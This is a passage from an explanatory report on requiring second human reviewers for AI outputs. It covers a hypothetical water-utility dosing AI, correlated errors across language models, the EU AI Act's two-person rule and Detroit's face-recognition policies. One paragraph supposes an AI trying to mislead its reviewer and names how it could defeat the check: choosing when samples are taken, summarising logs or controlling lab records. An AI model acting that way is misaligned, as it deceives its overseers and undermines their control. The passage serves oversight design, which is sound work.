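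To prevent a repeat of the November error, NORAD built a separate site for testing software. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, judged that both kinds of failure could have been prevented but warned that "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

### What two kinds of sensor cannot catch

Even when a launch is real, people can misjudge its purpose. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one seemed to be headed for the United States. A second sensor would only have confirmed that the missile was real. In 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket whose flight resembled that of a US submarine missile, and President Yeltsin activated the device he would have used to confer about a nuclear response. Forden argues that Russia's satellites must have reassured him by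 showing no mass launch from the American missile fields. The radar had correctly detected a rocket, and the satellite evidence helped to explain it.

Officers with only one kind of sensor have to judge a warning by whether it makes sense. In September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for several American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, did not pass on the alert, reasoning that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He was right, but this reasoning would not have applied if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false launches.

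Two sources also lose their value if a computer merges them before anyone looks. China has both infrared satellites and large warning radars, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that it probably does not require both to confirm an attack. Chinese military researchers are interested in using AI to combine data from many sensors into one verdict. This can reduce errors from noise in any single sensor, but it can also leave officers unable to tell which sensor detected what, and under time pressure they may trust a high-confidence verdict. Richter and Tom would regard a separate assessment for each kind of sensor as a sign of a better safeguard. They stress that Chinese practice is secret and their conclusion is uncertain.

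Checking a warning against a second sensor also takes time, and some commanders choose to skip it. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a US instruction from 2011, which newer rules may have replaced. Under that instruction, warnings of an attack on North America relied on both infrared and radar. For short-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, it allowed more false reports in return for speed, because such missiles arrive so quickly. The two-sensor method also works poorly for cruise missiles and bombers, which give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so satellites may not detect them.

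### A reviewer who never sees the AI's answer

The water utility's AI merges sources much as those Chinese systems would, combining the chlorine sensor and flow meter readings with the records to produce one recommendation. Two engineers who read that recommendation see the same merged information, like two officers at the same display.

Suppose instead that the utility gives the two engineers different evidence. The first engineer reads the AI's report and decides whether to approve it. Without seeing the report, the second engineer reads the raw sensor log and the result of a water sample that the laboratory tested by a different method, then writes down the dose she would choose. The software allows the change only if the first engineer approves and the second engineer's dose is close to the AI's. The table shows which errors each of them could catch.

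| Why the recommendation is wrong | Engineer with the AI's report | Engineer with the sensor log and laboratory sample |
|---|---|---|
| The AI misinterpreted accurate data | May notice, if the report includes the data | Will probably choose a different dose |
| The chlorine sensor has drifted | Sees a consistent but false account | Can see that the sample contradicts the log |
| The sensor and the laboratory instrument share a faulty calibration | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
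| The water contains something nobody tests for | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Both engineers learned the same wrong rule for dosing | Will probably approve | Will probably make the same mistake |

In the earlier example, engineers easily caught 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations but could not detect the other 4 from the screen. Suppose that 3 of those 4 come from the drifted sensor and 1 from an untested pollutant. If the laboratory sample reveals the drift nine times out of ten, the new arrangement lets through an average of 1.3 wrong recommendations instead of 4. The improvement comes from the sample, because an engineer who had only the raw log would still be reading a faulty sensor, though a slow, steady rise that matched no change in dose might make her suspicious.

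Dividing the evidence also protects against an AI that is trying to mislead. The AI can tailor its argument to the first engineer, but it cannot persuade a second reviewer who never reads that argument, and it cannot change the chlorine in a sample bottle. This protection disappears if the AI chooses when to take the sample, summarises the log for the second reviewer or controls the laboratory's records.

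If the utility consults the second engineer only when the AI recommends a change, she can guess that the AI has recommended one. The utility could therefore also ask her for a dose when the AI has recommended nothing, much as the FBI sends its blind verifiers cases without a match. If she worked from the data on a regular schedule, she could also catch cases where the AI fails to recommend a necessary change, which an approval rule misses.

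The drawback is that, working without the AI, she will make mistakes it would have prevented. If her dose differed materially from a good recommendation 10% of the time, 98 of the 980 good recommendations would lead to needless disputes. A fresh sample would settle many of them but cause delay. Laboratory results from a morning sample are also weak evidence about water that reaches the plant in the afternoon, so the arrangement suits slow adjustments better than emergencies.

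Separate evidence helps least when nobody can judge the question without the AI. Suppose the system predicts, from subtle patterns in hundreds of measurements, that an algal bloom will reach the intake in three days. The second engineer sees nothing unusual in the log and writes "no change". She would write the same whether the prediction was right or wrong, so her disagreement is not evidence against it, and a utility that always deferred to her would lose the benefit of the AI's predictions. She could still check whether the proposed dose would be safe if the prediction were wrong. The utility could also record the AI's predictions for several months without acting on them, then compare them with what happened.

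### Writing down a judgement first

Having someone work entirely without the AI is often too expensive. A cheaper arrangement is for the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, then revise the judgement if necessary.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they used an AI's suggestion. People had to make their own decision first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. The 199 participants followed wrong suggestions less often under these designs than when the AI displayed its suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced their over-reliance most, so an employer should expect complaints and attempts to skip the extra step.

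The method has a less obvious drawback. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-ray images with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. They did not take longer.

These results suggest that people who commit to an answer first become more attached to it, without necessarily getting better at recognising bad advice. At the utility, this attachment would mostly lead engineers to refuse good recommendations, because those are far more common than wrong ones. An engineer who became 5 percentage points more likely to refuse any recommendation would stop one more of the 20 wrong ones and 49 more of the 980 good ones. The extra refusals would do less harm if they led to another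 measurement rather than a final rejection. The reluctance to consult colleagues is a particular problem for a two-person rule, but the utility could require a discussion whenever the two written doses differ.

An engineer who writes down a dose before seeing the AI's recommendation will still arrive at the same low dose if she starts from the drifted sensor's false reading. She will then take the AI's recommendation as confirmation. Writing her dose first makes her reasoning more independent of the AI's, but she still relies on the same evidence.

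### Asking a different AI model

A utility short of engineers might ask a second AI model, preferably from another company, to review the first one's advice. Whether this helps depends on how often different models make the same mistakes, which researchers have recently measured in several ways.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models, now outdated, on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set with more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the more accurate models tended to share mistakes even across companies.

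The pattern seems to continue in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges picking the better of two answers, a task fairly close to reviewing advice. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for different versions of Google's Gemini, so changing supplier made almost no difference. The errors of less accurate models with downloadable weights were much less correlated.

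If two AI reviewers each approved 20% of the wrong recommendations, with a correlation of 0.42, the formula used earlier for two engineers gives an average of 2.1 out of 20 that both would approve. The average would be 4 for one reviewer and 0.8 for two independent ones. The second model would therefore provide a little over half the benefit of an independent one, if errors in judging written answers resemble errors in judging chlorine doses.

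Results from forecasting are more pessimistic. Spiro found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. He concludes that asking all three models is only slightly more informative than asking one. On this measure, a second person's errors would be much more independent than a second model's.

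Some pairs of models are exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored leading models on 62 tasks by how far their responses deviated from a standard. Most of the models deviated on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, was only 0.12. These scores compare whole tasks rather than individual wrong answers, and 62 tasks is a small sample. Still, the result shows that a utility could do better by testing particular pairs of models than by assuming all pairs are equally alike.

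Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose such pairs. They took 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts and measured how much one model's text helped a program compress another's, which it does more when the two texts share more patterns. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten other sets of questions, using a scale on which 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Overlap averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict fewer shared mistakes. Even the least similar pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, so the method would reduce shared mistakes but not eliminate them.

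Asking the same model repeatedly is a poor substitute for separate evidence. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. On 77% of difficult science questions, the older model GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and nearly half of those answers were wrong. In a small additional check, GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

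A second model could still be worth its low cost, because it can catch an arithmetic slip or an invented reading, and its objections give the engineers specific points to check. But people should treat its opinions with care. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) gave people a second opinion alongside an AI's recommendation. When participants always saw the second opinion, they followed the AI's wrong advice less often but also rejected more of its right advice, whether the opinion came from a person or another model. When participants could choose when to ask another person, they sometimes avoided the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice.

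The utility could also give the second model different data. If both models read the drifted chlorine sensor, both would recommend too little chlorine, even if their own errors were independent. If the second model received the laboratory results instead of the sensor readings, the two recommendations would differ, and the engineers would have a reason to inspect the sensor.

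## Laws and workplace rules that require two people to act on AI output

Lawmakers, police departments and employers have written two-person rules for AI output, in several cases after a machine's mistake harmed someone. Some rules set only the number of people who must approve. Others also specify what those people must check before approving, which matters more when they all rely on the same AI.

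### The European Union's rule on identifying people

The clearest example of a law requiring two people to act on AI output is Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. It applies to remote biometric identification, which Recital 17 describes as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data, such as an image of the face, with a database. A stadium that scans the crowd for banned fans would use such a system, but a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their own passport would not.

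The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* bars an organisation from acting or making any decision on a biometric match unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. A steward who has never learned to compare faces would not count, nor would one with no power to stop a colleague from ejecting a fan. The company that supplies the system is responsible first, and must either build the safeguard into the product or specify it for the customer to carry out.

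*Recital 73*, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the Act but is not itself binding, makes the rule easier to satisfy. The two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays", and automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough.

A stadium could therefore probably comply by having the operator and a colleague at the next desk each click "confirm". Both would see the same two photographs and know that the system had declared a match. The word "separately" suggests that each must make their own comparison, but neither passage bars the second person from knowing the first one's answer. Neither requires any evidence besides the match, such as a ticket in the fan's name, or any test of how often each person is wrong.

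A second check may still catch some errors, as reviewers did in the experiment on commercial face recognition. The EU AI Act also requires suppliers of high-risk AI to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. In Skitka's flight experiment, training people about this bias led them to follow fewer wrong instructions.

Inspectors will find it easier to confirm that two people approved an AI output than that both examined it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats the difficulty of testing human oversight rules as an example of a broader problem in governing AI. The circuit-board experiment suggests that logs of how long each person spent and which images they opened would help only a little.

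### Who escapes the European rule, and for how long

Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from Article 14(5)'s two-person requirement only if European or national legislators have decided that it would be disproportionate. The exemption covers the uses in which a false match can do the most harm, because police could jail a misidentified person rather than just turn them away, as a stadium would.

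Lawmakers had a practical reason for the exemption, because second checks take a lot of staff time when matches are common. If each check took 6.4 minutes, as the children's hospital nurses' double checks did, a border crossing with 1,000 matches a day would need 107 hours of work every day, while a police unit with ten matches a year would need about an hour a year. This is a much stronger reason to exempt busy border crossings than to exempt detectives investigating a single crime.

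Article 26(10) of the Act also forbids law enforcement authorities to take a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the output of a system that searches recorded images. For a false match, requiring something besides the AI's output is probably a better safeguard than requiring another person, as Article 14(5) does.

The rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union had planned to apply them to biometric systems from August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, so a private operator with an old, unchanged system may never need a second reviewer. Suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

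This law would not require the water utility to have two engineers even if it were in Europe. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in supplying water, so its general human oversight duties would apply, but the two-person rule in Article 14(5) covers only biometric identification. The 2026 amendments also narrowed "safety component" to systems whose supplier intends them to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, which excludes systems that only optimise performance or assist users. A supplier that sold the dosing system as a way to save chemicals might avoid even the general duties.

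### Three signatures in Detroit

Detroit police have had more than two people check face recognition matches for years. The software searches a database of mugshots for faces similar to the one in a suspect's photograph. A directive from the Detroit Police Department (2020) required at least two trained examiners and a supervisor to corroborate every search.

In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. She spent about ten hours in jail, and the police later admitted that they had the wrong person. If the examiners followed the directive in her case, three people accepted a false match.

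As another check, the department showed the carjacking victim a set of photographs, and the victim picked out Woodruff. The victim, unlike the examiners, had seen the carjacker, but the identification was weaker evidence than it should have been because the set included the same photograph of Woodruff that the software had matched. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that the police chief, James White, said this broke department policy and compared it to putting "a suspect's twin in a lineup".

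A witness's choice is much weaker evidence when software has selected the suspect for resembling the culprit. As an invented example, suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent suspect who merely fits the description 10% of the time. A pick is then six times as likely if the suspect is guilty. But an innocent person whom the software selected from a huge database might resemble the culprit so closely that witnesses would pick them 50% of the time. A pick would then be only 1.2 times as likely if the suspect were guilty. The resemblance that caused the software's error can also mislead the examiners and the witness, which makes this a common-cause failure.

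The detective had some evidence that did not depend on the resemblance. She knew that none of the witnesses had reported that the carjacker was pregnant, but she did not go back to ask them about it.

The lineup in Robert Williams's case was even weaker. Detroit police arrested him for a theft from a Shinola store after the software suggested him as a match. According to BridgeDetroit, the employee who picked him from six photographs had seen only the surveillance video, not the theft itself. The employee was therefore comparing Williams with the same footage the software had used.

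### What Detroit changed

Williams sued, and the city settled in 2024. The agreement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), includes the department's new rules. Two examiners and a supervisor must still sign each match, and the department may treat a match only as a lead. Before police make an arrest or request a warrant, the detective's commanding officer and the commander of Investigative Operations must also approve in writing.

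The more important changes concern evidence. Police may not arrest anyone based only on a face match and a lineup identification. They also need independent, reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone location data, and a supervisor must confirm that it exists before a witness sees any photographs. The form sent to the commanders has boxes for the kind of evidence the detective found, including a DNA match, a fingerprint match and phone records, so the commanders can consider evidence that the examiners did not see.

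The new lineup rules address what went wrong for Williams and Woodruff. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may be the witness, and the lineup may not contain a photograph that came from face recognition. The officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness that the police used face recognition.

Examiners must attach warnings to each match, including that the result will always be false if the culprit's photograph is not in the database. That warning might have helped the FBI's examiners in the Mayfield case. Examiners must also disclose how many other photographs of the same person the database holds. The rules include no reason for this, but if the database holds five photographs of someone and the software picked out only one, the resemblance may be a chance feature of that photograph.

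The first check still isn't blind. In slides that the Detroit Police Department (2024) presented shortly before the new rules, a second analyst reviews the results only if the first has found a possible candidate, so the second knows the first one's answer. The new rules require the first examiner to "corroborate" the lead with a colleague but do not require the colleague to work blind. The department could make this check blind, because it now runs so few searches that a second examiner could repeat each one from the beginning.

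Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that Detroit police ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The department told BridgeDetroit that the stricter rules led to the fall. It may also partly reflect publicity around the lawsuits and changes the chief made in August 2023, which included requiring two captains to review warrant requests.

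Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, compared with 60% of the 115 requests in 2020. Nine searches are too few to show whether examiners have become stricter. The department keeps no figures on how often face recognition leads to an arrest or conviction, so no one can tell whether the searches that were not run would have solved crimes or led to more false arrests.

The Detroit Police Department does not publish how often its reviewers are right either. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) counts requests, crimes, leads and policy breaches, and it recorded no breaches in 2025 up to mid-September. A false match that five people approved under the rules would not count as a breach. The settlement also required an audit of earlier arrests and warrants that followed a face match. The department has completed the audit but had not given BridgeDetroit a summary of the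 findings when the outlet reported on the fall in searches.

The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028. Until then the department may not reduce the number of supervisors who must approve an arrest, or weaken the rules on lineups.

### Human review that did not help

Elsewhere, police have reviewed a facial recognition match and still jailed the wrong person. In 2025 a woman using a fake military ID withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo used Clearview AI's software, which searches billions of photographs from the internet, and it suggested Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. They passed the result to the Fargo police, where a detective made his own comparison. According to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, he wrote that Lipps appeared to match the suspect's facial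 features, body type and hairstyle.

The detective was a second reviewer from a different organisation, but his check was not fully independent because he was comparing images of two women whom software had paired for looking alike. Nobody from the Fargo police contacted Lipps before US marshals arrested her. Her lawyers told MPR News (2026) that the department appeared not to have made "basic investigative efforts". Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, has said that relying on some of the information from West Fargo's system was "part of the issue", according to KEYT.

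Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in 2024 for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He is suing the detective, who he claims relied solely on a face match. In November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, let the case proceed, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The court has not yet decided whether the detective relied solely on the match.

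The judge objected to the lack of corroboration. Checking where Osorio was that day would have provided much more of it than having a second detective look at the same photographs. Courts do not always give people a remedy, though. In September 2025 another federal judge dismissed Woodruff's suit against a Detroit officer, while calling her arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

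The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, counts at least 14 people in the United States whom police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested because of face recognition. The count doesn't measure how well human review works, because it leaves out the false matches that reviewers caught and the wrongful arrests that never became public.

### Courts, software companies and banks

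Some employers have added a second check after embarrassing errors involving AI. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, the judges said an intern and a law clerk had used AI chatbots to help with the drafts, which had gone out before the usual review. Wingate wrote that a second law clerk must now independently review every draft before it reaches him, and that staff must attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

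Printing the cases may help more than having a second clerk review the draft. Nobody can print a case that a chatbot invented, so the clerk who prepares the draft will discover the invented case before anyone else reads the draft. The second clerk can look for subtler errors, such as a real case that does not support the point, by checking the printed text instead of the chatbot's account of it. However, both rulings went out because staff skipped an existing review, so the new one will help only if nobody can issue a ruling without it.

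The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon, after a series of outages, had told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI assistance. Amazon disputed parts of the report, saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

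A senior engineer might catch that error by remembering that the wiki is out of date. An engineer who checks the change against the same wiki would approve it, just as the utility's second engineer approves a dose based on the drifted sensor. Software reviewers have an advantage over the utility's engineers, though, because they can run many changes in a test system first.

Financial supervisors have generally focused on the AI model, not on a second approval of each output. Guidance on banks' models that the Federal Reserve and another US regulator issued in 2011 calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are objective about the model and able to get it changed. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks, advised them in 2024 to consider keeping a human, though not necessarily two, in control of what generative AI tells customers,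 at least in the early stages. Maker-checker still applies to a payment that a bank prepares with AI, but the supervisors did not design it to catch a model's errors.

Testing 1,000 of the water utility's recommendations against laboratory results can reveal that the system does badly whenever the sensor reads high, a pattern two engineers can't see by looking at one recommendation. But this kind of model review can't stop a new kind of error that appears after the test, so it works best combined with approving outputs one at a time.

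The table compares the four rules that require a second person.

| Rule | What the second person sees | Whether the check is blind | Evidence apart from the AI | Measurement of individual reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 14(5) | The images and the system's match | Not required, though the checks must be separate | Not required | Not required |
| Detroit police | Examiners see the match, and commanders see the detective's other evidence | Examiners, apparently not; lineup officers, yes | Required before a lineup and before an arrest | Not published |
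| Judge Wingate's chambers | The draft and the printed cases | The clerk works independently but reads the finished draft | The cases themselves | Not mentioned in his letter |
| Amazon, as reported | The proposed change | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

None of the four is known to measure whether a particular reviewer catches errors, although the experiments on loafing found that feedback on individual performance restored people's effort. Detroit's police and Wingate's clerks at least have to look at something the AI did not produce.

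### The objection that oversight rules give false security

Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to tell good advice from bad, which these policies expect them to do.

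His second objection, which applies however skilled the reviewers are, is that a government can more easily adopt an algorithm too flawed or contentious to use at all if it can point to a human check. The public feels protected, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who approved the output instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that sold it. A second signature could strengthen this effect, because two reviewers sound much safer than one even when they miss the same errors.

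Green proposes shifting the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public, or a body answerable to it, would then have to review and approve the justification.

Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners, which oversees the police department, approved the department's first face recognition policy in 2019 and a stricter one in 2024. The department must report to the board every week and evaluate the technology every year. The board's approval of the first policy did not prevent Woodruff's arrest in 2023. The department still lacks evidence that its examiners can reject a convincing look-alike, which it could gather by planting false matches among those they review.

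If the water utility followed Green's approach, it would test the two engineers before using the AI's advice. It might find that pairs catch nearly all wrong recommendations except those caused by faulty sensors. It could then buy a second sensor or decide not to use the AI for chlorine. Under a rule like Article 14(5), the utility would comply as soon as it appointed the engineers, whatever a test would have shown.

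### What a required second check adds even so

Green's objection is strongest against rules that rely only on the reviewers' judgement. A required second check also takes time, leaves a record and attaches a name to the decision, which can be useful even if the second person is no better than the first at spotting errors.

In several of the wrongful arrests, the evidence that cleared the suspect was easy to find, but nobody had looked for it. A mandatory pause helps only if the police use it to look for such evidence. Detroit's rule at least gives the detective a reason to look, because commanders have to be told what other evidence exists. Requiring a second click in a stadium's log doesn't give anyone a reason to look.

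Records let outsiders find mistakes that the reviewers missed. In Detroit, the report on a face match must accompany any warrant request, and prosecutors must receive it if they file charges. It names the examiner, the colleague who reviewed the match and the supervisor, and lists anything that makes the photograph unreliable. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, this allows courts and lawyers to act on information that helps the accused. They see the match later and may have their own evidence, so they are often better placed to find an error than another examiner in the same unit. In the Mayfield case, the FBI's verifier left no notes for anyone to examine.

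Naming a person is the part of the reply most open to Green's criticism. A named reviewer may take more care, but may also become a scapegoat for a system that someone else chose. Which of these happens depends partly on whether the reviewer could realistically have refused. Detroit's form lets commanders tick "approved" or "denied", and the department could publish how often they tick "denied".
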